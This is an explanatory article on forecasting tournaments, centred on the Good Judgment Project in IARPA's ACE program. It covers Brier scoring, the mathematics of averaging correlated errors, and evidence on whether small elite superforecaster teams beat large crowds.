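# Small elite forecaster teams versus large crowds in forecasting tournaments

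## How forecasting tournaments work and what they score

In a forecasting tournament, many people give probabilities for the same questions about the future, and organisers score those probabilities once the outcomes are known. The questions are mostly about politics, war and economics, such as whether a president will still hold office in March or whether two countries will sign a treaty by the end of the year. Because everyone answers the same questions under the same rules, organisers can compare people and methods. In particular, they can test whether a large crowd forecasts better than a small team of people who have already proved accurate.

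Ordinary political commentary is very hard to score. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, point out that a pundit who writes that something "might happen" could mean a probability as low as 10% or as high as 90%. Pundits who turn out wrong can also say that the event nearly happened, or that it will happen eventually. In a tournament, forecasters must give a numerical probability, and each question has a deadline.

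Most of the evidence on small teams and large crowds comes from one tournament, Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), which a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015.

### A question from opening to resolution

One early ACE question was whether all 17 eurozone countries would ratify the expansion of the European bailout fund before 1 November 2011. The wording specifies the event and the deadline, so anyone who checked the news in November should agree on the answer.

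The question opened on 4 October, according to the list that Moore, Swift and colleagues published with *Confidence Calibration in a Multi-Year Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*. Forecasters rated their own knowledge of the topic from 1 to 5, then entered a probability from 0% to 100%, which they could change as often as they liked until the question closed. It closed on 13 October, more than two weeks before the deadline, because the countries had all ratified. If any had not, the question would have stayed open until the end of the month and resolved as "no". *Probability Aggregation in Time-Series* (Satopää, Jensen and colleagues, 2014) plots the forecasts on this question day by day. They generally moved towards the right answer, though some individuals still disagreed strongly close to the end.

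Such questions are harder to write than they look. Another early one asked whether government forces would be involved in a "lethal confrontation" in either the South or the East China Sea by the end of 2011. It closed on 11 December, twenty days early. When the organisers asked again in January 2012, they changed the wording to a "significant" lethal confrontation, with an asterisk on the new word. Presumably a smaller incident than they had in mind had counted under the first wording.

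### The ACE tournament

The sponsor was the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence services. In its call for proposals, *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) Program* (2010), IARPA asked for methods of combining the judgments of many widely dispersed analysts into one forecast. The benchmark was the unweighted mean of the latest forecasts from each member of a separate group that the government had recruited. IARPA wanted the winning method to be 20% more accurate than this benchmark after one year, 35% after two and 50% after three.

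Five research teams from universities and industry competed. Each recruited its own volunteers and decided how to question them, what feedback to give them and how to combine their answers. IARPA planned about 100 questions a year, the same ones for every team. It drew on candidate questions that the teams submitted along with sources for checking the outcomes. According to *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, a US government case study, each team sent its forecasts every day to an independent evaluator, who scored them against what happened. The scores were for each team's combined forecasts, so individual volunteers' accuracy did not count separately.

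The winner was the Good Judgment Project (GJP), a group at the University of Pennsylvania led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock. IARPA stopped funding the other four teams after the second year, according to Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*, and GJP continued for two more years against control groups. Its margin of victory depends on the comparison. According to the government case study, GJP was about 70% ahead of the benchmark average. Tetlock and colleagues, describing their own project, report a 60% advantage over the simple average of GJP volunteers who worked alone without training, and a 40% advantage over the other teams.

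None of these figures isolates the effect of picking good forecasters, because GJP's victory also reflects training people, putting many of them in teams and combining their answers with a purpose-built formula. GJP also ran experiments inside the tournament, randomly assigning volunteers to different ways of working, which makes the project useful for the narrower question.

ACE ran for four seasons of about nine months each. *Crowd prediction systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) lists 85, 114, 147 and 136 resolved questions for the four seasons. Half of the questions stayed open for 82 days or more. IARPA (2017) later released the GJP data, which contain millions of forecasts, so outsiders can check the project's claims.

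GJP's volunteers needed at least a bachelor's degree and had to take about two hours of psychological and political tests. Of the 2,860 participants whom Moore and colleagues describe, 83% were men and 63% had postgraduate training. Anyone who made enough forecasts received a gift card, worth $150 in the first season and $250 after that. Accurate forecasters earned a place on a leaderboard but no extra money. In the data that Satopää and colleagues used, which covered 166 yes-or-no questions from 2011 to 2013, the median forecaster answered 36 questions, and people typically made one forecast per question. A "crowd" in this research therefore means several hundred educated volunteers, many of whom made a single forecast on a question and never updated it.

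### The Brier score

ACE used a score that dates from 1950, when the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed it for weather forecasts. Take the probability that the forecaster gave to each possible outcome, subtract 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for any that did not, square the differences and add them up. On a yes-or-no question, a forecast of 70% leaves 30% for "no". If the event happens, the score is

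(0.7 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18.

If it does not happen, the score is

(0.7 − 0)² + (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98.

Lower scores are better, ranging from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for a wrong forecast made with complete certainty. On yes-or-no questions, someone who always says 50% scores 0.5 whatever happens, so 0.5 is a useful baseline for knowing nothing about the answer.

| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
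|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| 80% | 0.08 | 1.28 |
| 95% | 0.005 | 1.805 |
| 100% | 0 | 2 |

The bottom rows explain why GJP warned its volunteers about extreme forecasts. Going from 80% to 95% gains less than 0.08 if the event happens and costs more than 0.5 if it does not. (Some authors, Satopää and colleagues among them, count only one of the two squared terms. That halves every score on a yes-or-no question and gives a scale from 0 to 1, so a Brier score means little until one knows which version it is.)

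The squaring is there for a reason. Suppose a forecaster privately believes that an event has a 70% chance and wonders whether to report something bolder. An honest 70% has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.98 = 0.42. Reporting 90% gives 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 1.62 = 0.50, and reporting 100% gives 0.60. Timidity costs something too, since 50% gives 0.50. In general, a person who believes p and reports q can expect a score of

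2(q − p)² + 2p(1 − p).

The report has no effect on the second term, and the first term is zero only when q equals p, so forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. Statisticians call such a score strictly proper. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), a study of forecasting skill, applies the term to the Brier score, meaning that it gives forecasters an incentive to report their true beliefs. Scoring by the plain distance between report and outcome would not give them that incentive. For a forecaster with a 70% belief, the expected distance is 0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q, which shrinks as q rises to 1, so the forecaster would do best to report certainty.

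The guarantee applies only to forecasters who want the best expected score. Those who care only about finishing near the top of a leaderboard may still prefer to gamble by submitting probabilities more extreme than they believe. A season of a hundred questions reduces the appeal of that gamble but probably doesn't eliminate it.

Because people could update their forecasts, GJP scored them for every day a question was open and averaged the daily scores, carrying the latest forecast forward on days without a new one. The bailout question was open for ten days, counting the first and last days. Someone who said 60% on 4 October and moved to 90% on 9 October would have scored 0.32 on each of the first five days and 0.02 on each of the last five, for an average of 0.17. A correct forecast therefore counts for more the earlier it is made. People could not profit by waiting until the answer was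 obvious, because GJP filled in the days before a person's first forecast with the average score of the active forecasters in the same experimental group. If that average was 0.40, a latecomer who entered 90% on 9 October would have finished with a score of 0.21.

For questions with ordered answers, such as brackets for the number of refugees on a given date, GJP used a variant of the score that penalized small misses less than large ones.

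A Brier score also depends on how hard the questions were. A score of 0.2 may be poor on near-certainties and excellent on close elections, so comparisons between groups only make sense when the groups forecast the same questions over the same days.

### Calibration and discrimination

Two forecasters can have the same Brier score for different reasons, so researchers often split the score to measure calibration and discrimination separately. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often events happen. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 60%, about 60% occur. Discrimination is how well a person's forecasts separate the events that happen from the ones that don't. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecaster useful. Satopää and colleagues give the example of a place where it rains on 45% of days. An expert who forecasts a 45% chance of rain every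 day is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't distinguish rainy days from dry ones.

Imagine ten events, of which five happen. Ann says 50% to all ten. Ben says 80% to five of them, four of which happen, and 20% to the other five, one of which happens. Cara sorts the events exactly as Ben does but says 100% and 0%. The Brier score equals a term for the uncertainty in the questions (0.50 here), plus calibration error, minus discrimination:

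| | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Cara | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.40 |

Cara knows as much as Ben but loses points by overstating it. Her problem is easier to fix than Ann's, because an analyst who has seen Cara's past record can move her forecasts towards the middle and recover Ben's score. No such adjustment helps Ann, whose forecasts contain no information. When one group of forecasters beats another, an advantage in calibration might therefore disappear after adjustment, while an advantage in discrimination means that the group could tell apart cases that the other group could not.

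### A person's score and a group's score

Much of the confusion about elite forecasters comes from mixing up individual and aggregate accuracy. Individual accuracy is the score of one person's forecasts, or the average of those scores across a group. Aggregate accuracy is the score of the group's single combined forecast.

A team's combined forecast can score quite differently from its average member. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 40% chance, another gives it 10%, and it does not happen. Their Brier scores are 0.32 and 0.02, which average 0.17. The simple average of their forecasts is 25%, which scores 0.125. Under Brier scoring, a simple average never scores worse than the average member, but it can score worse than the best member, as it does here.

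The claim that "superforecasters beat the crowd" is ambiguous. It might mean that the average elite forecaster outscores the average ordinary one, or that a single elite forecaster outscores the whole crowd's average forecast, which is much harder. The first can be true even when the crowd's combined forecast is better than the elite group's, because averaging may do more for a large group whose members err in different directions. A person choosing between the two panels needs to know how their combined forecasts compare. Atanasov and colleagues note that earlier publications on GJP's elite forecasters had concentrated on individual performance. Tetlock and colleagues had reported that averaged elite forecasts beat the rival research teams, but those teams differed from GJP in many ways besides who was forecasting.

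### Polls, markets and the elite

One of the two ways GJP collected forecasts was the prediction poll, the method described so far. Each person states a probability and receives a score after the event, and a formula combines everyone's probabilities. The formula can be a simple average, or it can give extra weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records. An opinion poll instead asks people what they want or intend, and nobody scores the answers.

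In a prediction market people trade contracts on the event. Atanasov and colleagues use a contract that pays one dollar if the Republican candidate wins the US presidency and nothing otherwise. If it trades at 30 cents, the market's forecast is about 30%. A trader who thinks the true chance is higher has a reason to buy, which pushes the price up, and a trader who thinks it is lower has a reason to sell. The price thus does the combining that a formula does in a poll. GJP's markets used play money. Each trader started with 10,000 play dollars, contracts paid out 100 or nothing, and the last price before midnight Pacific time served as that day's forecast. (GJP tried two designs, one in which people traded with each other and one in which they traded with an automated market maker.)

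GJP's main conditions, meaning the groups in its experiments, were these:

| Condition | How people worked | Seasons |
|---|---|---|
| Independent polls | Alone, stating probabilities | 1 to 4 |
| Team polls | In teams that shared information | 1 to 4 |
| Prediction markets | Alone, trading with play money | 2 to 4 |
| Elite team polls | In teams made up of elite forecasters | 2 to 4 |
| Elite market | Alone, trading against other elite forecasters | 4 |

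Team members could argue and share evidence online, but they did not have to agree, and each entered a separate forecast. In the first season, GJP also tried showing people the group's consensus before they gave their own forecasts. Moore and colleagues report that people forecast poorly under this arrangement, and GJP dropped it.

After each season, GJP invited the top 2% of volunteers in each condition to become elite forecasters, which it called "superforecasters", for the following season. It ranked people by Brier score in polls and by earnings in markets. Superforecasters kept their status in later seasons unless they dropped out or asked to go back. It is hard to tell how much of such a ranking is skill and how much is luck, especially with only one season of results.

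The sub-elite crowd consisted of the remaining 98% and all the newcomers. The name is slightly unfair to the newcomers, who had no track record yet. The elite differed from the crowd in more than track record. Once GJP had picked them, they worked with or traded against one another, and GJP paid for them to travel to workshops, which it did not do for the crowd.

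## Why a few skilled judges can beat many average ones, and when they cannot

Averaging works because people's errors partly cancel. The more alike the errors are, the less they cancel, and a short formula shows when a crowd's size makes up for its members' lower skill.

### The error of an average

Suppose n judges estimate the same quantity. Each judge's error (the estimate minus the truth) averages zero over many questions, so its variance, s², is also the judge's expected squared error. The errors of any two judges have correlation r, which is 0 if one judge's error doesn't help predict another's and 1 if all the judges make the same error.

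The error of the simple average is the sum of the n errors divided by n. The variance of that sum contains n variances of s² each and n(n − 1) covariances of rs² each, one for every ordered pair of judges. Dividing by n² gives the expected squared error of the average:

[ns² + n(n − 1)rs²] / n² = s²(r + (1 − r)/n).

Adding judges shrinks only the (1 − r)/n part. The rest, s²r, comes from errors the judges share and does not change with the number of judges.

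Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, make the same point by showing that a set of dependent sources is only as informative as a smaller number of independent ones. For n equally skilled judges whose errors correlate at r, that number is n/(1 + (n − 1)r), a formula that *Why Are Experts Correlated?* attributes to Clemen and Winkler. At a correlation of 0.3, 400 judges are equivalent to about 3.3 independent judges, and so are a million.

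When the estimates are probabilities, the truth is 0 or 1, so s² is half a Brier score on the 0 to 2 scale. Part of every error then comes from surprise at the outcome, which all judges share, and this raises r for elite and crowd alike. The formula also assumes that errors average zero. If all the judges share a bias of b, this adds b² to the squared error at every group size. Stafford, in *How to outsmart a crowd of 5000 people in 4 minutes*, describes an audience whose average guess for the height of the Eiffel Tower was 344 metres (it is 324). The same audience's average guess for the number of Roman emperors was 19.5, when there were 134. Stafford attributes the low guess to people relying on the famous emperors they could remember, and a bigger audience would have made the same mistake.

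### Twelve judges against four hundred

In an invented example, the crowd has s² = 1 and r = 0.3, and the elite team has s² = 0.6. These values show how sensitive the result is to each quantity.

| Number of judges | Crowd, r = 0.3 | Elite, r = 0.3 | Elite, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 3 | 0.533 | 0.320 | 0.400 |
| 4 | 0.475 | 0.285 | 0.375 |
| 12 | 0.358 | 0.215 | 0.325 |
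| 50 | 0.314 | 0.188 | 0.306 |
| 400 | 0.302 | 0.181 | 0.301 |

The crowd of 400 scores 0.302, where lower is better. If the elite judges' errors are as correlated as the crowd's, three elite judges lose to the crowd (0.320), but four beat it (0.285), and twelve score 0.215. If the elite judges' errors correlate at 0.5, however, twelve score 0.325 and lose. Twelve tie with the crowd at a correlation of about 0.46. At 0.5, even 400 elite judges would only tie with it.

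Each judge's error has a part that everyone in the group shares and a part that is the judge's own. An ordinary judge here has 0.3 of shared error variance and 0.7 of individual noise. An elite judge in the right-hand column, with s² = 0.6 and r = 0.5, has 0.3 of each. Such a judge is more accurate than an ordinary one, but a small panel of them does worse than a crowd of 400, because the shared error is just as large and averaging 400 people already removes nearly all the individual noise. To beat a large crowd, a small elite team must have less shared error than the crowd. In the r = 0.3 column, the elite's shared part falls to 0.18, so twelve of them are enough.

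Correlated errors also give a small group its chance of beating a large crowd. If everyone's errors were independent, the crowd of 400 would win, scoring 0.0025 against 0.05 for the twelve elite judges. When r is the same in both groups, the twelve win only if it is above about 0.11.

### Size and diversity, or accurate members

Researchers have disagreed about which side of this trade-off matters more, and Atanasov and colleagues describe two camps. One holds that a wise group should be large, diverse and egalitarian. James Surowiecki's book *The Wisdom of Crowds* is subtitled "Why the many are smarter than the few", and the social scientist Scott Page stresses diversity. The other camp holds that accurate crowds consist of accurate people, so an organisation should find those people and ask only them.

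Page's argument relies partly on a mathematical identity. For any set of estimates, the squared error of the average equals the average squared error of the individuals minus the variance of their estimates, which Page calls diversity. For the earlier pair of forecasts, 40% and 10%, diversity on the Brier scale is 0.045, which equals the difference between the pair's average score (0.17) and the score of their averaged forecast (0.125).

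Reia and Fontanari (2020) argue in *Wisdom of crowds* that adding diversity does not necessarily lower the error, because the two terms on the right of the identity cannot move independently. Someone who joins with a wild guess raises both the diversity and the average individual error. They checked forecasts of US economic output from 1968 to 2019, made by panels averaging 37 economists, and found that the average forecast tended to be further off when the economists disagreed more. This refutes the idea that more diversity always means less error, but it is little help in choosing whom to put on a panel, because some quarters are hard to predict, and a hard quarter produces both disagreement and error.

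A stronger argument for diversity comes from a 2004 model by Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which a randomly selected group of problem solvers outperformed a group of the best ones. The best were too similar and worked from a narrower range of approaches, as PBS's *When Does the Wisdom of the Crowds Turn Into the Madness of the Mob?* explains, so in the terms used here their r was too high.

In *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014) worked out the statistics of combining judgments from people who may differ in bias, variance and correlation. They call a crowd wise if a weighted average of its members' judgments has a lower expected squared error than the judgment of one member drawn at random, where the draw may favour skilled members. By this definition, crowds are nearly always wise. Even when members are biased, averaging usually beats trying to pick the best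 judge, unless one can identify that judge with certainty. They also reanalysed another team's experiment, in which sports bettors had been given misleading information, and found that the crowd's predictions were poor but still better than the individuals'.

They also found that independence is not the ideal. A crowd gains most over its members when their judgments are as negatively correlated as possible, so that one tends to be too high when another is too low, and a less skilled judge can therefore be the better addition. Suppose a panel has one elite judge with s² = 0.6. A second elite judge whose errors correlate with the first's at 0.5 brings the average's error down to 0.45. An ordinary judge with s² = 1 and independent errors brings it down to 0.40. (Large groups can't take this very far. The formula would give a negative squared error if r fell below −1/(n − 1), so the average correlation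 among 400 judges cannot be lower than about −0.0025.)

However, this is not evidence against small elite teams. Davis-Stober and colleagues compare a crowd with one person, and a panel of twelve is also a crowd.

### Select crowds of estimators and economists

In *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (2012), Mannes, Soll and Larrick ranked judges on past accuracy, averaged the estimates of the top few, and compared the result with the top-ranked judge's estimate and with the average of everyone's. They used 40 data sets from laboratory studies, in which nearly 1,400 people estimated things like temperatures, distances and prices. They also used about 28,000 forecasts of six US economic indicators, which professional economists had made six months ahead between 1969 and 2009.

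Each score is a method's error divided by the average error of the individual judges on the same question, so 1 means no better than a typical judge and lower is better. The rows for small crowds show averages across crowd sizes from two to ten.

| Method | Laboratory estimates | Economists |
|---|---|---|
| Average of everyone | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Top judge on the last question | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Top judge on the whole record | 0.75 | 0.90 |
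| Small crowd chosen on the last question | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Small crowd chosen on the whole record | 0.58 | 0.76 |

Relying on one top judge was the worst strategy in both sets of data. Mannes and colleagues cite Sung Won Sohn, the most accurate of roughly 50 economists in a *Wall Street Journal* survey for the second half of 2005. For the next six months, Sohn ranked 34th on economic growth and 32nd on inflation.

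Small crowds did much better than top judges, but their advantage over the whole crowd was narrow. In the laboratory data, no small crowd chosen by performance on a single previous question beat the average of everyone. When judges were chosen on their whole record, it took seven to beat that average. Among the economists, three were enough when the ranking used only the previous period, and six when it used the longer record. I wouldn't rely much on these exact thresholds, because the researchers tried every size from two to ten and some of the differences barely reached statistical significance.

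Averaging also improved on individual judgments by less among the economists (21%) than in the laboratory (37%), which suggests that the economists shared more of their errors.

People can easily choose too few judges, as another experiment found. Mannes and colleagues gave students a record of 11 economists' interest rate forecasts over 24 half-yearly surveys and let them pick whom to follow. Averaging all 11 forecasts gave a mean error of 0.48 percentage points. Always following the previous period's top two gave 0.51, the top three 0.47, and the best policy, a group of six, 0.46. When students were free to choose any number, they most often chose two. Only 16 of the 80 participants did better than averaging all 11 forecasts.

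The published article, *The Wisdom of Select Crowds* (2014), extended the analysis to 90 data sets and recommended about five judges. It also simulated crowds of 50 to find when each strategy wins. Tisdall's lecture slides, *Consensus* (2026), explain the two conditions that mattered: how much the judges differ in skill, and how often two judges fall on opposite sides of the truth, which the researchers call bracketing. Bracketing becomes less common as judges' errors become more correlated. If errors follow a normal distribution, about 40% of pairs bracket the truth at r = 0.3 and a third do at r = 0.5. The whole crowd does best when skill is fairly even and bracketing is common. A single expert does best when skill is very uneven, bracketing is rare and the expert is easy to identify. In between, select crowds are the safer choice. Longer track records improve the selection, with diminishing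 returns, and adding or dropping a few judges makes little difference.

In Fuqua School of Business' *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, Soll recommends selecting a few skilled judges when there are 30 to 100 people one could ask. In the economists' data, the ten economists with the best records over the previous five quarters beat the full panel, and adding more people to those ten made the forecast worse.

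### Smarter crowds in fantasy soccer

In *The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds*, Goldstein, McAfee and Suri (2014) studied a much larger pool than 50 economists, an online game with about 2.5 million players. Each player manages an imaginary team of real English Premier League footballers and scores points based on how they perform. Every week the player names one footballer as captain, who earns double points. Goldstein and colleagues treated this choice as a vote, so a crowd's pick for the week was its most popular captain. The crowd's score was the total points those captains earned over the 38 weeks of the 2012/13 season.

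The researchers ranked managers with a simple model that used only how many seasons each had played and how well they had placed. They fitted it to earlier seasons, excluding the 61,635 managers they later tested it on. The model explained 21% of the variation in scores, so much of the variation came from luck and from skill that it couldn't measure.

Copying a random manager's captains would have earned 212 points. Following the vote of all 61,635 managers would have earned about 280, and so would following the vote of 30 or more chosen at random. This fits the formula's prediction that the benefit of adding managers shrinks quickly. Crowds of top-ranked managers earned more than 300 at every size up to 10,000, although 93% of the top 10,000 managers failed to reach 300 with their own choices.

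This is good evidence that a group chosen by a rough measure of past skill can beat the whole crowd, but weaker evidence that a very small panel can. The winning groups had thousands of members, and the smallest groups' scores changed sharply as individual managers joined. The data also cover only one season, and large and small crowds must often have picked the same captain, so the gap between them may depend on a few weeks.

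Goldstein and colleagues' theoretical model gives a rule for when to stop adding people. Suppose judges vote independently between two options, and define a judge's edge as their chance of being right minus 50%. If k judges have an average edge of μ, the majority's reliability depends on kμ/√k, their total edge relative to the noise. Adding a judge with edge m improves that ratio only if m is more than (√(k² + k) − k)μ, which is close to half of μ once k is more than a handful. In a group whose members are right 70% of the time on average, adding someone who is right 60% of the time helps, but adding someone who is right 59% of the time hurts. Goldstein and colleagues describe the rule as adding anyone who is not "half bad". When they assumed that the best judge is right 80% of the time and that skill declines gradually down the ranking, the best group had 61 members.

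With majority votes, a small group can beat a larger one from the same pool without being selected for skill. In research by Mirta Galesic and colleagues, reported by the Santa Fe Institute, groups of about five to seven randomly chosen people were likely to outperform larger ones on either-or decisions. If people are right 90% of the time on four-fifths of the questions and 40% of the time on the deceptive rest, a majority of five gets about 86% of all questions right. A huge crowd gets every easy question right and every deceptive one wrong, for 80%. When estimates are averaged and scored by squared error, however, the larger of two groups from the same pool never has the higher expected error. GJP averaged probabilities, so its small elite needed an advantage in skill to beat a larger crowd.

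### What the elite argument assumes

Choosing a small panel over a large crowd makes sense only if forecasters differ in skill, those differences persist, someone can identify them before the questions resolve, and the people chosen do not all make the same errors.

If all judges were equally skilled, dropping some would only leave fewer forecasts to average. But the difference in skill doesn't have to be large. If judges' errors have a correlation of 0.3, twelve judges beat a crowd of 400 as long as their individual error variance is below 0.84 times that of the crowd's members.

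Persistence matters because some of the people at the top of any ranking were lucky. Suppose half of the elite's apparent advantage is luck and their true s² is 0.8. The twelve then score 0.287, which still beats the crowd's 0.302, but the correlation at which they would lose drops from 0.46 to 0.32. A little extra agreement in their mistakes would be enough to sink them. (How far skill persisted among GJP's volunteers is a question for its season-to-season data.)

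Identifying skilled forecasters in advance generally requires scoring their forecasts. Atanasov and colleagues cite Tetlock's earlier finding that education, professional experience and eminence have surprisingly little to do with forecasting accuracy, and Mannes and colleagues review studies in which people mistook confidence or talkativeness for expertise. Huang, Broomell and Golman, in *Getting More Wisdom from the Crowd*, add that a track record must be both known and stable to be useful for favouring better judges. Setting up a small elite therefore takes a lot of work. GJP needed a large crowd first, because it found its top 2% by scoring thousands of people on hundreds of questions.

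The last assumption is the hardest to check from individual scores, because a person can have an excellent Brier score and still make the same mistakes as everyone else on the panel. It may not have held for GJP, because most of its elite forecasters worked in teams that shared information, and Davis-Stober and colleagues cite an experiment in which people's estimates became more correlated once they could see one another's. Sharing can also correct a mistake the whole team would otherwise have made, so it could raise or lower r.

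## Elite and large crowds compared in the fourth season of the IARPA tournament

The most direct test of a small elite against a large crowd took place in GJP's fourth season, which ended in 2015. By then GJP had enough superforecasters to fill both a set of polling teams and a market, and it also ran a sub-elite version of each. Atanasov and colleagues compared the combined forecasts of these four groups in a paper published online in 2024 and in print in 2025.

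### Who was in the four groups

| | Elite | Sub-elite |
|---|---|---|
| Team polls | 139 people in ten teams | 430 people |
| Market | 122 traders | 404 traders |

(One table in the paper swaps the two sub-elite numbers, but both crowds had more than 400 people either way.)

All four groups forecast the same 136 questions. The elite and sub-elite polls worked the same way, and so did the two markets, so differences in how the groups worked don't distort the comparison. In the polls, an algorithm combined all the teams' forecasts. It dropped older forecasts, gave more weight to people with good records, and pushed the result away from 50%. The researchers had set its parameters on the first three seasons, so they could not tune it to the questions they were scoring. Both markets used the automated market maker.

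GJP randomly assigned ordinary volunteers, 62% of whom were new that season, to polls or markets, but it let many superforecasters choose between the elite teams and the elite market. Of the 107 who were active as superforecasters in the third season, 85 chose the teams and 22 the market. New superforecasters mostly stayed with the system they knew. All 82 who had qualified as traders went to the elite market, and 45 of the 47 who had qualified in ordinary teams went to the elite teams.

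### The size of the elite's advantage

These are the Brier scores of each group's combined forecast:

| | Sub-elite | Elite | Elite advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 0.215 | 0.173 | 20% |
| Team polls | 0.203 | 0.156 | 23% |

Across both systems, the elite scored about 0.045 lower than the large crowds, an improvement of 21%. The standard error was 0.010, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001), and the true advantage plausibly lies between 0.025 and 0.065. Atanasov and colleagues also used a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, and found that the elite's advantage was 14% in the markets and 18% in the polls.

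A 21% cut in squared error can reflect a difference of only a few percentage points in the forecasts. On yes-or-no questions, someone who always gave the right answer a 68% chance would score about 0.205, and someone who always gave it 71% would score about 0.168. The gap is also small compared with the variation between questions, since each group's scores had a standard deviation of 0.24 to 0.33. It showed up clearly because all the groups faced the same questions and there were 136 of them. Within a single system, the standard error of the elite's advantage was 0.014. On only ten questions it would be about 0.05, as large as the advantage, and the crowd could easily score better by luck.

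The choice between polls and markets mattered less. Polls' Brier scores were 0.015 lower (better) on average, but that difference could be chance (standard error 0.010, p = 0.13). Atanasov and colleagues call this a statistical tie. The data fit anything from an advantage of about 0.035 for polls to one of 0.005 for markets, so they don't prove that the systems are equally good. The elite teams also had far more veteran superforecasters than the elite market did, which may have helped the polls a little. The researchers doubt that random assignment would have changed the conclusion, because relative Brier scores would have had to shift by about 25% for the elite market to win by a statistically significant margin.

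### Better discrimination, equal calibration

The researchers also split each group's score into calibration and discrimination:

| | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite teams | 0.009 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| Sub-elite teams | 0.008 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Elite market | 0.021 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| Sub-elite market | 0.011 | 0.38 | 0.24 |

The term for the uncertainty in the questions was 0.61 for every group. (The scores are higher than those in the previous table because this version gives no credit for near misses on questions with ordered answers. The uncertainty is above 0.50, the maximum for yes-or-no questions, presumably because some questions had three or more possible answers.)

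The elite teams were no better calibrated than the ordinary teams, and the elite market was slightly worse calibrated than the ordinary one. The elite groups' whole advantage came from discrimination, so rescaling the crowd's final forecasts could not have eliminated it.

Among individuals, by contrast, superforecasters in the second season beat members of ordinary teams on both calibration and discrimination (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014, *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*). Combining many people's forecasts with a good algorithm seems to have fixed the ordinary forecasters' calibration but not their disadvantage in discrimination.

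The elite market's larger calibration error came at least partly from prices that were too close to 50%. When the researchers moved the prices closer to 0% or 100%, the market's Brier score fell from 0.173 to 0.161, close to the elite teams' 0.156.

### How few elite forecasters were enough

The elite groups were less than a third the size of the crowds, but 139 people is still a lot for a panel, so Atanasov and colleagues tested how fewer forecasters would have performed. They could not do this for the market, because traders respond to one another's prices and removing some would have changed what the rest did. But the ten elite teams had a reason to keep information from one another, so the researchers could drop whole teams and score the others. For each number of teams from two to nine, they drew ten random sets and took the simple average of the forecasts.

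| Forecasters | How combined | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Ten elite teams | Full algorithm | 0.156 |
| Ten elite teams | Simple average | 0.166 |
| Two elite teams (24 to 28 people) | Simple average | 0.176 |
| Sub-elite teams | Full algorithm | 0.203 |
| Sub-elite teams | Simple average | 0.228 |

Cutting the number of elite teams from ten to two worsened the score by only 6%. The two-team panels averaged 0.176, while the simple average of more than 300 sub-elite forecasters scored 0.228. All ten two-team panels beat the crowd's full algorithm.

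Replacing the large crowd with elite forecasters improved accuracy more than replacing the simple average with the full algorithm. The crowd's simple average scored 0.228, where lower is better. Applying the full algorithm to the crowd's forecasts lowered the score to 0.203, while taking a simple average of the elite's forecasts lowered it to 0.166. Atanasov and colleagues report that the elite's simple average beat the crowd's full algorithm by 15%, but the difference between their reported scores is 18%.

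If each team counts as one judge in the formula for the error of an average, the scores for two and ten teams imply a shared error of about 0.164, plus an error of 0.025 divided by the number of teams. A single elite team would then score about 0.19 on average, though nobody tested single teams in this analysis and some would surely have done worse. In a crowd of more than 300, most of the 0.228 must be shared error. The elite teams therefore had a lower shared error than the crowd, which a small group needs to beat a very large one.

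The average elite forecaster in the small panels answered more than 70% of the questions and made over five forecasts on each. Elite forecasters probably did much more work than ordinary ones. In the second season, according to Mellers and colleagues, superforecasters answered 95 questions on average and made 7.8 forecasts per question, while members of ordinary teams answered 61 and made 1.6. That is very roughly 740 forecasts per superforecaster and 100 per ordinary team member. If the fourth season was similar, two elite teams entered about as many forecasts as 200 ordinary volunteers. An organisation that hires 25 good forecasters and asks each for a single estimate shouldn't expect the same result.

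Low effort also worsened the crowd's score of 0.228. Ordinary volunteers seldom updated their forecasts, and a simple average includes everyone's latest forecast, even one that is months old. The full algorithm dropped many of those old forecasts, so its score of 0.203 is a fairer measure of what the crowd knew.

### Was it selection?

GJP chose the elite for their skill, but the superforecaster title, the workshops and contact with other superforecasters could also have improved their forecasts. Experience could have helped too, since they had completed at least one season and most of the crowd had just joined.

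*Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers, 2015) finds support for four explanations of superforecasters' success: their cognitive abilities and styles, the skills they had developed for the task, their motivation, and their richer working environment. It concludes that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created".

Before GJP set up the elite teams, it informally asked experts what to expect, and they disagreed completely. Tetlock and colleagues report that some thought the winners had been lucky or that the title "superforecaster" would go to their heads, while others expected the title to become a self-fulfilling prophecy. The teams' results proved the pessimists wrong but didn't settle how much the title contributed. Tetlock and colleagues wanted future tournaments to test how well superforecasters would do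 without the title, and how well regular forecasters would do if told they were "late bloomers".

GJP invited everyone who qualified into the elite groups, so the tournament did not separate the effect of selection from the effect of special treatment. GJP could have separated them by promoting a random half of those who qualified and leaving the rest in the ordinary groups without telling them. The difference between the halves would have measured the effect of special treatment, and the unpromoted half would have shown what selection does by itself. Atanasov and colleagues also say that they cannot simulate a looser cutoff, such as the top 5%, because people just below the line never worked under elite conditions.

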